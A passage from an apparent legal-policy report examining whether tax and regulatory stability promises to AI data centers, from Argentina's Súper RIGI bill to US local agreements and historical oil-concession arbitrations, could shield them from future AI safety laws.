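Súper RIGI is a statutory freezing clause for taxes. Taxes created after a company joins do not apply to it, and neither do increases in existing taxes (Article 77). Under Article 80, an increase can be a higher rate, a repealed exemption, or a new way of calculating the taxable amount that makes it larger. Article 81 lists the few exceptions: Congress may raise the rate of value-added tax, extend temporary taxes already in force, let temporary exemptions expire, and close avoidance schemes.

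The company can enforce this protection without going to court first. Under Article 79, it may reject any demand from the tax agency above the protected amount, and if it has already paid, it can deduct the excess from its other national taxes. When the dispute concerns a new or changed tax, the agency must prove that the company's tax burden has not risen. Similarly, a company that believes a new central-bank currency rule breaches its protection can notify the bank and continue under the old rule. If the bank disagrees, it must ask the company for an explanation and then issue a reasoned decision. An appeal suspends that decision until the case is finally over.

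Article 78 also lets the company benefit from any later tax cut while exempting it from increases. Daniel and Sunley warned that this asymmetry could undermine tax reform.

The result depends heavily on the form of the rule, as the $10 million inspectorate levy shows. The Argentine term for tax, *tributo*, includes fees and special contributions, so the levy would probably count as a new tax, and a data center that joined earlier would not pay it. A law requiring every large data center to spend $10 million a year on its own testing would not be a tax. Under Article 75, the company would have to comply and could not claim the cost back. An Argentine government that wanted an AI inspectorate could therefore impose the duties but might have to fund the inspectors from general revenue. A full economic-equilibrium clause would reverse the ranking of the two measures.

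### Operation without interruption

Article 74(c) guarantees the company's right to operate "without interruptions" unless a court orders otherwise after the company has had a chance to defend itself. Press reports that only a court order could suspend a project's operation are therefore accurate and, if anything, understate the rule. The article makes no exception for emergencies. It also has no 30-year limit, because it treats continued operation as essential throughout the project's useful life. Rights under the regime end only when the project ends, when the company goes bankrupt or withdraws, or as a penalty for breaking the regime's own rules.

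Article 74(c) is in tension with the duty to hold local permits. If a province revoked a data center's environmental permit, the company could argue that the article still required the province to get a judge's order before closing the site. Read literally, the article also covers an AI regulator's order to stop a facility immediately, even though Article 75 does not cover AI law.

### The route to arbitration

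Articles 109 to 112 cover every dispute between the national government and a company in the regime. If the parties do not settle within 60 days of the company's notice, the company may choose arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, the International Chamber of Commerce or ICSID. It does not have to appeal to an Argentine authority first, and Article 104 sets aside any deadline for filing the claim.

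Three arbitrators decide the case, none of them from Argentina or the home country of the majority shareholder. Except in cases under the ICSID convention, the legal seat of the arbitration must be outside Argentina, in a country that has joined the 1958 convention on enforcing foreign awards. Foreign shareholders can also bring claims themselves under the International Chamber of Commerce or ICSID rules. While the case runs, the company keeps all its rights, and any penalty it is challenging stays suspended.

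Article 111 provides a parallel route by declaring that rights acquired under the regime are protected investments under Argentina's investment treaties. An investor from a treaty country would not have to persuade a tribunal that a tax incentive counts as an investment, which states often contest. Article 109 covers the application and interpretation of the whole regime, so a dispute over the right to operate without interruption could go through the same process as one over taxes.

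### What the Senate changed

The bill stalled in the Senate over local industry and electricity. By September 1, 2026, the government had accepted changes on national suppliers and power for large data centers, according to Perfil's *Súper RIGI* (2026). It hoped for a vote on September 10. Two days later it still lacked the signatures for a committee report, although the negotiated changes already required data-center projects to have their own electrical substations, according to M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026).

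The committees signed their report on November 20, with three senators in partial dissent. El Destape lists six changes. One opens the regime to new projects in existing industries if they use different processes, technologies or environmental standards and are larger than any other project in their sector in Argentina. An AI campus could then qualify by being larger and more advanced than the country's existing data centers, without having to prove that its activity is new. Projects that use a lot of power would have to account for their grid connection. Perfil's *Qué dicen la Ley de cabotaje y el Super RIGI* (2026) also lists a price preference of up to 15% for national suppliers, duty-free imports of capital goods for them and higher fines for companies that break the rules.

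Article 17 of the June text already contained the 20% quota for local suppliers and the study of effects on natural resources, though Impacto Castex credits the Senate with both. The quota applies only if local firms can match market price and quality.

Because of the Senate's amendments, the Chamber has to vote again. Milei placed the bill on the agenda for special sessions from December 1 to 31 (Infobae, *El Gobierno publicó el decreto de la convocatoria a extraordinarias*, 2026). As of December 4 the full Senate had not yet voted, though the Chamber had tentatively scheduled its final vote for December 17 (Balza, *Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre*, 2026). Súper RIGI was therefore still a bill, and of the two regimes, only RIGI gave anyone enforceable rights.

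### Stargate Argentina

Stargate Argentina most obviously fits either regime. OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a campus of up to 500 megawatts, at a cost of up to $25 billion. By mid-2026 no one had reported an approved RIGI application for it, and without approval the project has no stability guarantee.

Súper RIGI may give investors a reason to wait. Article 8 excludes any company that has applied to RIGI, along with similar projects from the same corporate group, even if the company withdraws its application. An investor that filed under RIGI would therefore lose the chance to pay Súper RIGI's 15% profits tax. Spending early would not help either, because Article 13 counts only investments made after the implementing rules take effect toward the $1 billion minimum. This incentive to wait is inferred from the bill, and ordinary problems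 with finance or power could easily delay a campus of that size. If Congress passed the bill in late December and officials used all the time it allows them, the first approvals would come around August 2027.

### Whether the promise brings investment

In the message accompanying the original bill, Poder Ejecutivo's *Ley de Régimen de Incentivo para Grandes Inversiones en Nuevas Industrias*, the government justifies RIGI by blaming decades of unstable rules, excessive taxes and currency controls for the lack of large investments. Vernon's obsolescing bargain supports this reasoning. A promise of stable terms is worth most in a country whose past governments have often changed them, and a data-center developer that has borrowed abroad needs assurance that it can still buy dollars to repay its lenders. In Decree 105, the government also credits RIGI with contributing significantly to investment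 in key sectors, exports and jobs.

The opposition accepts that Argentina needs investment but denies that RIGI is the way to get it. Its report cites OECD figures showing that Argentina received $3.1 billion in net foreign direct investment in 2025, the first full year after RIGI began, compared with $13.2 billion for Chile, $40.9 billion for Mexico and $76.9 billion for Brazil. The gap with Chile is the most significant because Chile's economy is smaller than Argentina's. But net figures subtract the money that foreign owners take out, so withdrawals by older investors can hide new investment. Mines and gas plants also take years to build, so much of the spending on them may not appear in the 2025 figures.

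The critics' June 2026 report also put announced RIGI investment at $124 billion and actual spending at $762 million, about 0.6% of the announced amount. The figures come from opponents of the regime, and a low share was to be expected because the implementing rules were less than two years old. Even so, $762 million is less than the combined minimum investment for four projects. The announced total is not yet evidence that the regime works.

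Neither comparison shows what would have happened without RIGI. Some projects would have come anyway, and for those the state gives up revenue and gains nothing. The opposition cites Vaca Muerta, the large shale field in Patagonia, which it says matured with active local suppliers. Investment there did not require RIGI, but RIGI may still have brought more.

Evidence from the oil industry is similarly inconclusive. Britain and Norway attracted decades of North Sea investment without promising oil companies fixed tax rules, and Britain raised their taxes repeatedly. But both countries had reliable courts and rich fields, and Argentina's government would say it needs the promise because investors trust its institutions less. Shemberg's finding that freezing clauses were most common in sub-Saharan Africa fits that explanation, but it shows only that investors ask for stability where they see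 risk, not that they would have stayed away without it.

Both regimes also combine stability with lower taxes. For a data center with $100 million of taxable profit a year, the difference between RIGI's 25% rate and Súper RIGI's 15% rate is worth $10 million annually, a present value of about $94 million over 30 years at a 10% discount rate. If more investors came under the new bill, it would be hard to tell whether the lower rate or the stability had attracted them.

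The guarantee may be longer than it needs to be, since years 21 to 30 account for only $9 million of that $94 million. If Argentina offered the same tax rate for 20 years, investors would keep about 90% of the value, and the country would regain its freedom to legislate a decade earlier. Lenders, who plan over ten to twenty years, would lose little. The Senate's requirement that each data center have its own substation could matter more to investors if it delays grid connection, which Carnegie ranked above tax breaks.

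## Stability terms in other data-center agreements

American cities and counties offer data-center developers their own stability promises. These mostly cover land use, which local governments control, and do not extend to state or federal law. In 1979 California's legislature set rules for such contracts, called "development agreements", in which a city or county locks in the planning rules for one site.

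### Planning rules held constant

The California legislature attributed wasted resources, higher housing costs and weaker investment in planning to uncertain approvals, according to the findings reproduced in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010). Oil companies would recognize these concerns. Under Section 65866, unless the parties agree otherwise, the rules on permitted uses, density, design and construction standards are those "in force at the time of execution of the agreement." A developer with a development agreement therefore gets a freezing clause for planning law by default.

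Under the current text in Public.Law's *Government Code section 65866*, the city can apply new rules that do not conflict with the frozen ones. It can also refuse later applications on the same property, or attach conditions to them, under old or new rules. Under section 65869.5 of the *Government Code*, if a later state or federal law prevents compliance with part of the agreement, the parties must modify or suspend that part as far as necessary. The section provides no compensation for the developer. A development agreement with a city would therefore not protect a data center from the $10 million inspectorate levy, which would be a state law unrelated to planning.

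Some cities give developers more protection than California's default rule, which lets a city add requirements that do not conflict with the old ones. DeKalb, Illinois, agreed that no ordinance or code it adopts after approving a data-center project will apply to the developers unless they accept it, according to *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a review of such contracts by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research organization. The developers can therefore benefit from a looser rule and ignore a stricter one, though they must still comply with state and federal law.

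Frederick County, Maryland, has an agreement with Catellus, the master developer of a campus on a former aluminum-smelting site. The agreement defines "Impairing Actions" as county zoning, regulatory or legislative acts that reduce density, restrict use or otherwise undermine the developer's ability to build. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, any such act is automatically a breach and suspends the developer's deadlines while it lasts. The county has 60 days to fix the breach. After that, Catellus can seek damages, but it must go through non-binding arbitration before it can sue.

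Maryland law limits this protection. *Lillian C. Blentlinger, LLC v. Cleanwater Linganore, Inc* (Watts 2017), an opinion of the state's highest court, identifies the governing statute as sections 7-301 to 7-306 of the Land Use code. Section 7-304 freezes local rules on the use and density of the land, but lets a county apply a later law that it finds essential to residents' health, safety or welfare. A county safety rule could therefore apply to the campus. It is less clear whether Catellus could still claim damages, because a rule that restricted use would also meet the definition of an Impairing Action. In 2020 the Frederick County Council capped the term of these agreements at eight years, with a possible extension of up to five.

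It is unusually easy to see what Catellus would give for the Frederick promise. The company would pay more than $110 million, including $40 million for a community center and recreational space and $30 million for a school, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026). That is about half of the $215 million in taxes and fees that Catellus expects the finished campus to generate each year. The county also obtained a cut of nearly 20% in the planned buildings and a lower limit on drinking water, so the $110 million is not the price of the zoning freeze alone. Catellus must also publicly support future state legislation to tax the business property of data centers, whereas Argentina's regime shields companies from new taxes.

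### Lancaster's exemption from a law not yet passed

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money or limits on its project to the community that will host it. *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026), from the Sabin Center, a climate-law center at Columbia University, notes that few such agreements exist for data centers and uses Lancaster, Pennsylvania, as its case study. Although these agreements mostly list the developer's duties, Lancaster's also contains a stability promise.

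The City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) is a 20-year agreement with three companies that own the sites of the Lancaster AI Hub. The Hub is to have three data-center buildings on two campuses, and its first tenant is CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. The owners agreed to contribute $20 million for community and clean-energy projects, to use no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day at each campus, and to get their electricity from clean sources or pay if they fall short.

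City staff were preparing zoning rules for data centers when the parties drafted the agreement. Section 12.2 provides that the hub's design, construction and operation "shall not be affected or impacted by such legislation." For the western campus, the exemption holds only if the owners submit land development plans within two years. The city accepted this before the public hearings on the new rules, so residents seeking stricter limits could no longer change the outcome for the hub.

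Lancaster's agreement exempted the developer from a law that was widely expected, whereas Britain's model contracts leave the cost of foreseeable laws with the investor. The owners had a reasonable case for the exemption, because the city's zoning officer had advised them in February 2025 that existing rules permitted the project, and they had since bought land and begun demolition.

The promise is otherwise narrow. It covers only the pending zoning legislation, so a separate ordinance passed in 2030 would apply to the hub. Under section 13.4, state and federal law prevail over the agreement, which is enforceable only so far as it is consistent with city law. That last condition is hard to reconcile with an exemption from a city law. A court would probably apply the specific exemption over the general clause, but the wording is open to argument.

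Disputes go to the county court or the federal district court. The parties agreed that money would not be an adequate remedy and that a court could order performance, so an owner facing the new zoning rules would most likely ask a judge to block them. CoreWeave could not do so itself, because section 13.3 gives no rights to third parties.

### Payments in lieu of tax

Local governments also offer stable property taxes through payments in lieu of taxes, which are agreed amounts that a company pays instead of the ordinary tax. In one common arrangement, a public body takes title to the company's equipment, which exempts the equipment from property tax, and leases it back to the company. Warrenton, Missouri, plans to issue $85 billion in bonds for such an arrangement. The developer would pay most local bodies 25% of the normal equipment tax for 15 years, extendable to 20, but would pay the ambulance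 and fire districts the full amount.

A percentage gives a company less protection against tax increases than a fixed sum. Suppose the normal tax on a data center's equipment is $100 million a year and the company pays 25% of it, or $25 million. If the tax rate rises by a fifth, the normal bill becomes $120 million and the company pays $30 million, so it bears a quarter of the increase. A company that pays 0% would not bear any of the increase, however high the rate goes.

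The Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority's *Economic Development Financing Term Sheet* offered hyperscalers 0% on movable property, which would include servers, for 25 years. On land and buildings, the percentage fell from 65% to 40% as investment and jobs grew. The term sheet had no clause on changes in law, but 0% for 25 years would have had the same effect for this one tax. A footnote excluded the "typical 4–7-year technology refresh" from the company's investment total, which implies three to six refreshes within the term. The company could add property to the arrangement whenever it asked, so chips bought two decades after opening could also enter at 0%. Neither side was bound to sign a final contract, and the offer expired on January 31, 2026.

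The data-center agreement in Festus, Missouri, has something closer to an economic-equilibrium clause. The developer agreed to pay the community $40 million over ten years on condition that it receives an abatement of its equipment tax. If the abatement ended, the developer could stop paying, which would partly protect it from a change in tax policy even without a change-in-law clause.

Such deals can cost a town more than they bring in. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, promised a 70% tax rebate for 20 years, worth an estimated $529 million, and will receive $18 million for a community fund, about 3% of the rebate's value. The tax the city still collects may be more than the land would otherwise have yielded. The Federation of American Scientists recommends against tax incentives that run beyond five years without a chance to renegotiate, because nobody yet knows how the value of these properties will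 change. These arrangements concern only the taxes they name, so none would exempt a data center from an inspectorate levy or a testing duty.

### How many agreements exist, and who can read them

The Federation of American Scientists says its review covers ten executed agreements, though the closing summary mentions eight. The smaller figure appears to be left over from its *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* (2026), published a month earlier. The review compares ten places, but "executed" is too strong for some of their agreements. Frederick County was taking public comments until September 10, 2026, the day the review appeared. The St. Louis entry refers to a final agreement still to come, and the Warrenton entry is based on a cost-benefit analysis.

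At least three of the ten agreements contain a promise about later local law: DeKalb, Frederick County and Lancaster. The true number may be higher, because the review has headings for subjects such as water, noise, taxes and remedies but none for legal stability, and its entry for Lancaster omits the zoning exemption.

The number is hard to establish because developers and officials often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements. In August 2026, the Federation of American Scientists knew of only one data-center agreement, Lancaster's, that was both fully executed and posted publicly. It found most of the others publicly available somewhere and needed records requests for the rest. According to the September review, however, all nine agreements besides Lancaster's came from records requests. In either case, residents had to know that a contract existed before they could request it.

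Some contracts protect confidentiality after signing. If someone requests records from DeKalb, the city must give the company time to review them, redact them or decide to refuse, and the company will defend or compensate the city if the requester sues. El Paso lets its developer mark documents as confidential. By contrast, Festus must record its agreement publicly within 90 days, and Lancaster's agreement is a public record by its own terms.

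Local stability terms matter more as local rules multiply. The Federation of American Scientists tracked 42 local measures on data centers across 24 states, and 33 of them date from 2026, including a ballot measure scheduled for that November. Fourteen were moratoria and 23 were zoning ordinances. A council drafting one of these may not know that an earlier council exempted the largest data center in town. Local promises do not protect against state action, however. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium on data-center permits, which a city could not have contracted out of.

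### Memoranda that bind and memoranda that do not

The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Centers Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), signed with the data-center company CyrusOne, is a contract despite its title. CyrusOne warrants that the memorandum is a "legal, valid and binding obligation," and the state can recover the exempted taxes if the company defaults. In return for at least $500 million of investment and 25 jobs, the company receives a 20-year tax exemption, issued in five-year steps. Tenants can also obtain the exemption if they sign a short agreement of their own.

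Illinois's agreement with CyrusOne treats later laws in nearly the opposite way from a stabilization clause. CyrusOne must comply with "all applicable" federal, state and local laws for the project, and the agreement doesn't limit these to laws in force at signing. Failure to comply is a default, and the company must be in compliance to renew its tax exemption every five years. If Illinois later required data centers to report serious AI incidents, a company that ignored the rule could lose its exemption in addition to facing any penalty under the new law. Illinois publishes the agreement with planned investment, project costs and wages redacted.

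National governments have also signed much weaker memoranda with AI companies. Britain's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, both public, describe cooperation on matters such as public services and AI infrastructure. They are expressly not legally binding, so neither could hold British law constant.

Britain's commitments to data centers are similarly conditional. Osborne Clarke's *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the government has pledged cheaper electricity from April 2027 for data centers in its "AI growth zones," subject to legislative timetables. The note adds that OpenAI paused its multi-billion-pound British data-center project amid uncertainty over copyright reform. A promise of stable planning rules or taxes would not have removed that uncertainty.

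Canada signed a memorandum with the AI company Cohere in 2025, South Korea signed one with OpenAI, and Japan's government has announced cooperation with OpenAI. Any binding stability term would more likely be in a separate contract for land, power or tax, often between a different public body and a project company. The same is true of the large campus announced for the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 and of the data-center projects that Indian states are competing to attract. The announcements alone are not enough to establish whether those contracts contain such a term.

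The Indian national government's 2026 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centers. Like any tax holiday, it would not by itself stop a later parliament from ending it early. Whether one parliament can prevent a later one from doing so is a constitutional question.

### Data embassies

A data embassy keeps data under one state's law while the servers are in another. Estonia set one up in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement between the two governments, so that copies of its state records would survive an attack on its territory. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for comment in April 2025, would extend the arrangement to commercial computing.

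The consultation draft proposes three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve a foreign government's own needs. In an extended hub, a company would operate the data center under the foreign state's law. Both would require an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign government. In a virtual hub, a cloud provider would host customers' content under the law of an approved foreign state. The draft gives companies no enforceable rights, and a final law could define the hubs differently.

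A data embassy replaces the host's law with another state's, which can keep changing. Suppose an American cloud company hosted customers' content in Saudi Arabia, in a virtual hub under US law. If Congress later required reports on dangerous AI systems, the new duty could apply in the hub at once. If Saudi Arabia adopted the same duty, it might not apply there, depending on whether the final hub law treated a customer's AI model as "content." Under a freezing clause in Saudi law, by contrast, the company would have to obey the Saudi rules that existed at signing.

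With a data embassy, the host state therefore immediately gives up more than it would under a stabilization clause: it loses control over the protected content, including under its existing rules. It would keep more control over everything else, because a virtual hub covers content and would not in itself freeze taxes, building standards or electricity rules. A company that wanted those held constant would need a separate stabilization clause.

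The United States has little reason to object to American law applying to American cloud companies abroad, but a middle power that hosts them might, because a data embassy would give another government part of the host's authority over the building and the operator. If the host later wanted that authority back, it would have to deal with that government as well as the company.

### The instruments compared

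| Instrument | Law held stable | Duration | Exceptions | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California development agreement | Planning and construction rules | Set in each agreement | New local rules that do not conflict; later state and federal law | Statute: yes |
| DeKalb, Illinois | All city ordinances and codes | Not given in the published summary | State and federal law; new ordinances the developer accepts | On request, with company redactions |
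| Frederick County, Maryland (under review in September 2026) | Zoning and other county rules that limit the project | Construction period; county cap of 8 years plus up to 5 | Later laws essential to health, safety or welfare | Once recorded |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Exempt from one pending set of zoning rules | 20-year agreement | State and federal law; western campus if plans are late | Yes |
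| Northwest Louisiana term sheet | Share of property tax due | 25 years | Higher payments if jobs fall short | Yes, but not binding and now expired |
| Illinois and CyrusOne | None in the compliance terms; grants a tax exemption | 20 years, in five-year steps | Company must obey all applicable laws | Yes, redacted |
| British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI | None | Not applicable | Not binding | Yes |
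| Saudi virtual hub (2025 draft) | None; foreign law replaces Saudi law for customer content | While the hub keeps its status | Matters other than content | Consultation draft: yes |

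## Whether a government can bind its successors

In *Motilal Padampat Sugar Mills* (1979), the Indian Supreme Court held the state of Uttar Pradesh to a promise of sales-tax relief because a company had relied on it when building a factory. The court added that no such promise could stop a legislature from legislating. A later Indian parliament could therefore end the proposed data-center tax holiday before 2047, whatever ministers had told investors.

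Two principles conflict when a government tries to bind its successors. A state can make contracts and must keep them (*pacta sunt servanda*). But it also holds its lawmaking power on behalf of the public and cannot sign it away, since otherwise one government could take a choice from every later one. *Thrones and dominations* (Le Peuch and Austen-Baker, 2013) describes how writers on stabilization clauses usually treat this conflict. Most assume that the clauses aim to limit sovereign power, then object either that they hold back environmental and human rights standards or that they are useless because no contract can limit sovereignty. The two objections cannot both be true of the same clause in the same court, so much depends on who hears the dispute and under what law.

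Whether a government can bind its successors also depends on the remedy. A court can refuse to apply a new law to the investor, or it can apply the law and order the state to pay. Courts have been much more willing to order payment, which leaves the legislature free to act.

### Texaco and AGIP

Between 1955 and 1968, Libya granted fourteen oil concessions to two American companies, Texaco Overseas Petroleum and California Asiatic Oil. Clause 16 barred the state from infringing the companies' contractual rights without their agreement (an intangibility clause). It also provided that later changes to the petroleum regulations would not apply to those rights "except with its consent," meaning the company's (a freezing clause). In 1973 Libya nationalized by decree 51% of the two companies' property and rights under the concessions, and it did the same to seven other oil companies. A decree of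 September 1974 took the remainder from Texaco and California Asiatic only. Both decrees promised a committee to set compensation, but the arbitrator saw no evidence that it had ever met.

Libya refused to name an arbitrator, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed the French law professor René-Jean Dupuy to decide the case alone. Dupuy accepted that customary international law gives every state the right to nationalize, but he thought a state could not use this right to override a specific promise in an international contract. Both Libyan and international law let a state make commitments to foreign companies. He reasoned that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes such a commitment, so it cannot later cite its sovereignty as a reason to break it. Clause 16 also left Libya free to legislate on petroleum for everyone else, and exempted these two companies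 from new rules only for a limited time, according to the excerpts in Trans-Lex's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977).

ICCA's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977) reports that Dupuy held that Libya had breached the concessions and ordered it to perform them. Within months, the companies accepted Libyan crude oil as a settlement, so no court had to decide whether anyone could enforce such an order against a government.

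Libya's monarchy had granted the concessions, and Muammar Gaddafi's government, which took power in a coup in 1969, nationalized them. International law normally holds a state to its obligations when its government changes, even by revolution. The new government had also agreed to amend the concessions in 1970 and 1971, so it could hardly claim to have merely inherited them. The award's main weakness as a precedent is that Libya did not take part in the arbitration. Dupuy considered a memorandum in which Libya had objected to the arbitration, but nobody argued the state's case before him.

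Two years later, an ICSID tribunal used much the same reasoning against Congo. ICCA's *AGIP SpA v People's Republic of the Congo* (1979) describes how Law 1/74 brought petroleum distribution in Congo under state control. The Italian company AGIP had agreed to sell the government half of its Congolese subsidiary in return for promises that the subsidiary would remain a private-law company and that later changes in company law would not alter its structure. The government nationalized the subsidiary anyway in 1975.

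In ICSID's *Agip Spa v. The Government of The People's Republic of the Congo* (1979), the tribunal found that Congo's actions were incompatible with the stabilization clauses. The arbitrators reasoned that Congo had accepted the clauses freely and kept its full power to legislate for everyone to whom it had made no such promise, but could not rely on the new rules against AGIP. Dupuy also sat on this tribunal, with a Danish president and an Iranian arbitrator, so the two awards are not fully independent.

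### Kuwait's sixty-year promise

Kuwait, unlike Libya, took part in its arbitration and largely won on the stabilization clause. In 1948, while the country was under British protection, its ruler granted the American company Aminoil a sixty-year oil concession. Article 17 barred him from annulling the concession through legislation, administrative measures "or by any other act whatever," and required both sides to agree to any change in its terms. In September 1977, Decree Law 124 ended the concession, transferred all of Aminoil's assets to the state and set up a committee to assess fair compensation. Trans-Lex's *Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)* (1982) reproduces the decree's main provisions.

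In *Government of the State of Kuwait v. American Independent Oil Company* (1982), extracted on Trans-Lex, the tribunal rejected two of Kuwait's arguments against the stabilization clauses. Kuwait called the clauses a colonial imposition, but it had confirmed them in 1961, after independence, and again in 1973. Kuwait also argued that they only restated ordinary contract law. The tribunal replied that every clause must have some worthwhile purpose, and that these protected the company from a party with the powers of a state.

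The Aminoil majority accepted that a state can promise not to nationalize. According to *Aminoil Revisited* (Hunter and Sinclair 2005), the promise must be express and last for a limited time. Article 17 did not mention nationalization, and the arbitrators would not infer from general words that Kuwait had given up the power for sixty years. They read the clause as forbidding only confiscation, a taking without fair compensation. Because Kuwait had provided for compensation, the nationalization was lawful.

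The majority also found that the contract had changed over nearly thirty years. In 1961 Aminoil agreed to consult the ruler about new terms if other Middle Eastern governments began to receive more from their concessions. It later accepted higher taxes and government control of oil prices, and in 1971 it proposed becoming a contractor to the state. The tribunal held that, because of this history, Kuwait could end the concession early, provided it respected the balance of the bargain.

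The third arbitrator, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, agreed with the result but not with this reading. He thought the clauses covered any measure ending the concession early, and that paying compensation did not make a forced taking less confiscatory. The jurist F.A. Mann called the majority's interpretation a blatant distortion of plain language. Hunter and Sinclair report both criticisms. Hunter had been one of Kuwait's lawyers.

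Fitzmaurice had the better argument on the wording. International law already required compensation for nationalized property, so a clause that forbade only uncompensated takings would have added little. That is hard to reconcile with the tribunal's own rule that every clause must have a purpose. The majority's reading still gave the clause some effect, because the arbitrators considered it when assessing the company's legitimate expectations and therefore its compensation.

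The *Aminoil* conditions would matter most to a data center if the government's promise were vague. Argentina's guarantee names the fields of law it covers and normally lasts thirty years, so it would probably be express and limited enough to meet them. A general assurance of "legal stability" would be a weaker basis for exemption from a new law on AI testing. The majority's reasoning on conduct also gives companies a reason to object to new rules at once. A data-center operator that accepted each new reporting duty without protest might later find that its contract had changed, as Aminoil's had.

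### Why the governing law mattered

A host's parliament can amend its own country's law but cannot amend international law alone. Coale (2002), in *Stabilization Clauses in International Petroleum Transactions*, expects a court that applies the host's law to declare a stabilization clause invalid. Developing countries, which usually granted the concessions, have therefore argued for applying their own law, while the richer countries where the oil companies are based have argued for international law.

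Coale also describes a theory that a stabilization clause itself moves the contract out of the host's law and into international law. This is close to circular, because the theory relies on the clause to show that international law applies, while the clause depends on international law for its validity. An investor has a stronger argument if the contract contains a separate choice-of-law clause.

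The governing-law clause in the Libyan concessions referred to the principles of Libyan law, which Dupuy distinguished from the country's particular rules. He reasoned that a decree could change a rule but not the principle that contracts are binding, which Libyan and international law shared. He held that a private company can have certain international rights, but only for interpreting and performing its contract. He did not treat the contract as a treaty or the companies as states.

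The choice of law was less decisive in the other two cases. AGIP won under an agreement that relied mainly on Congolese law, with international law as a supplement. In *Aminoil*, the parties left the choice to the tribunal, which started from Kuwaiti law, found that international law formed part of it, and saw no conflict between them. Kuwait won on the clause even though international law applied, so an investor can get the governing law it wants and still lose over what the clause covers.

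Scholars have long disagreed about the effect of choosing international law to govern state contracts. *Internationalization and Stabilization of Contracts Versus State Sovereignty* (Paasivirta 1990) surveys their positions. Mann held that a contract under international law was as safe from national legislation as a treaty. Sereni thought the idea absurd and compared it to applying French or English marriage law to cats and dogs. Wolff accepted that a state can promise another state not to legislate but denied that it can promise a company the same. Paasivirta concluded that arbitral practice was slightly closer to Mann's view than to Sereni's. He also found no recent tribunal that had refused to apply international law because one party was a private company.

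A government that hosts data centers would lack one argument that helped Kuwait in the *Aminoil* arbitration. The tribunal drew on a 1962 United Nations resolution declaring that states may freely dispose of their natural resources, and the judge Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga thought this principle overrode contracts. Computing uses a country's land, water and power, but it is not a natural resource in that sense, so a government defending an AI safety rule would have to rely on its general power to protect the public.

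### Britain, Canada and Australia

English courts start from the state's freedom to act. During the First World War, the British government assured a Swedish shipping company that its ship could leave again if it brought a cargo to a British port. Officials then refused to let the ship go, and the company sued for breach of contract. In *The Amphitrite* (1921), Mr Justice Rowlatt held that there was no valid contract. He said the Crown can bind itself by a commercial contract but cannot "fetter its future executive action." According to I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog, British and Canadian courts have since disagreed about whether the Crown may restrict its prerogative powers, which it holds without a statute.

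Rowlatt's rule concerns the executive. Parliament is freer still, because under British constitutional doctrine no Parliament can bind a later one, and a contract with ministers has less force than a statute. Rowlatt's rule does leave room for promises to pay. The British model contracts that Shemberg studied divide the cost of new laws without preventing anyone from passing them, so they resemble the commercial contracts that Rowlatt said the Crown could make. The hard case is a promise so expensive that ministers cannot afford to act. English courts have not decided how large a payment must be before the clause becomes a fetter on the government.

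Newfoundland appointed Andrew Wells to its utilities board until he turned 70, then passed a law that abolished his post. In *Wells v. Newfoundland* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court held that the legislature could abolish the post but that the province still owed him damages under his contract. The court said a legislature can also cancel such a debt if it does so in clear words.

In 2020, Western Australia's parliament overrode the state's iron-ore agreement with Clive Palmer's company Mineralogy, which an earlier parliament had given the force of a statute. An arbitrator had found the state in breach of the agreement, and the new law ended the arbitration and extinguished the company's claims. The High Court of Australia upheld the law in 2021. A Singapore company controlled by Palmer then took Australia to investor-state arbitration, where it first had to show that it was a genuine foreign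 investor.

### Winstar and the unmistakable promise

American law sets out most clearly how a government can keep its power to legislate and still have to pay for using it. In the 1980s, as hundreds of savings banks failed, federal regulators persuaded healthier ones to take over some of the failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill toward their legally required capital. In 1989 Congress largely ended the practice. Many buyers suddenly fell short of the capital requirement, regulators seized some of them, and three buyers sued.

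In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against the government, seven to two. Under American law, a court will not find that the government has surrendered a sovereign power unless the contract does so in unmistakable terms. Justice Souter, writing for four justices, thought this test did not apply because the regulators had promised to bear the cost if the law changed, not that Congress would leave it alone. Damages for breaking that promise would not prevent Congress from regulating banks. Three other justices applied the test and found the promise clear enough to pass.

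Souter also explained when compensation would amount to a restraint, using a tax refund as his example. A government that promises to refund a tax has in effect promised not to collect it, so the unmistakable-terms test applies. Under his distinction, an investor would need unmistakable wording in a federal contract to get the inspectorate levy refunded. Compensation for having to spend the same sum on testing would look more like the bank regulators' promise, because the data center would still have to do the testing.

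The government would also have the defense, against both claims, that it is not normally liable under its contracts for public and general laws. This defense failed in *Winstar*, where Souter's opinion stressed that the 1989 law was aimed largely at the government's own bargains with the banks. A safety law covering every large data center would be much more general, so the contract would have to explicitly shift the risk of such laws to the government.

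The US Constitution forbids American states, but not the federal government, to pass laws that impair contracts. Even so, a state cannot bargain away its power to protect public health, safety and morals. In 1867 Mississippi chartered a lottery company for twenty-five years, but it banned lotteries soon afterward, and the Supreme Court let the ban stand in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). The court has, however, held states to tax exemptions since the early nineteenth century. An American state that promised stability to a data center would thus be bound more tightly on tax than on safety.

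### Peru's law-contracts and Colombia's legal-stability law

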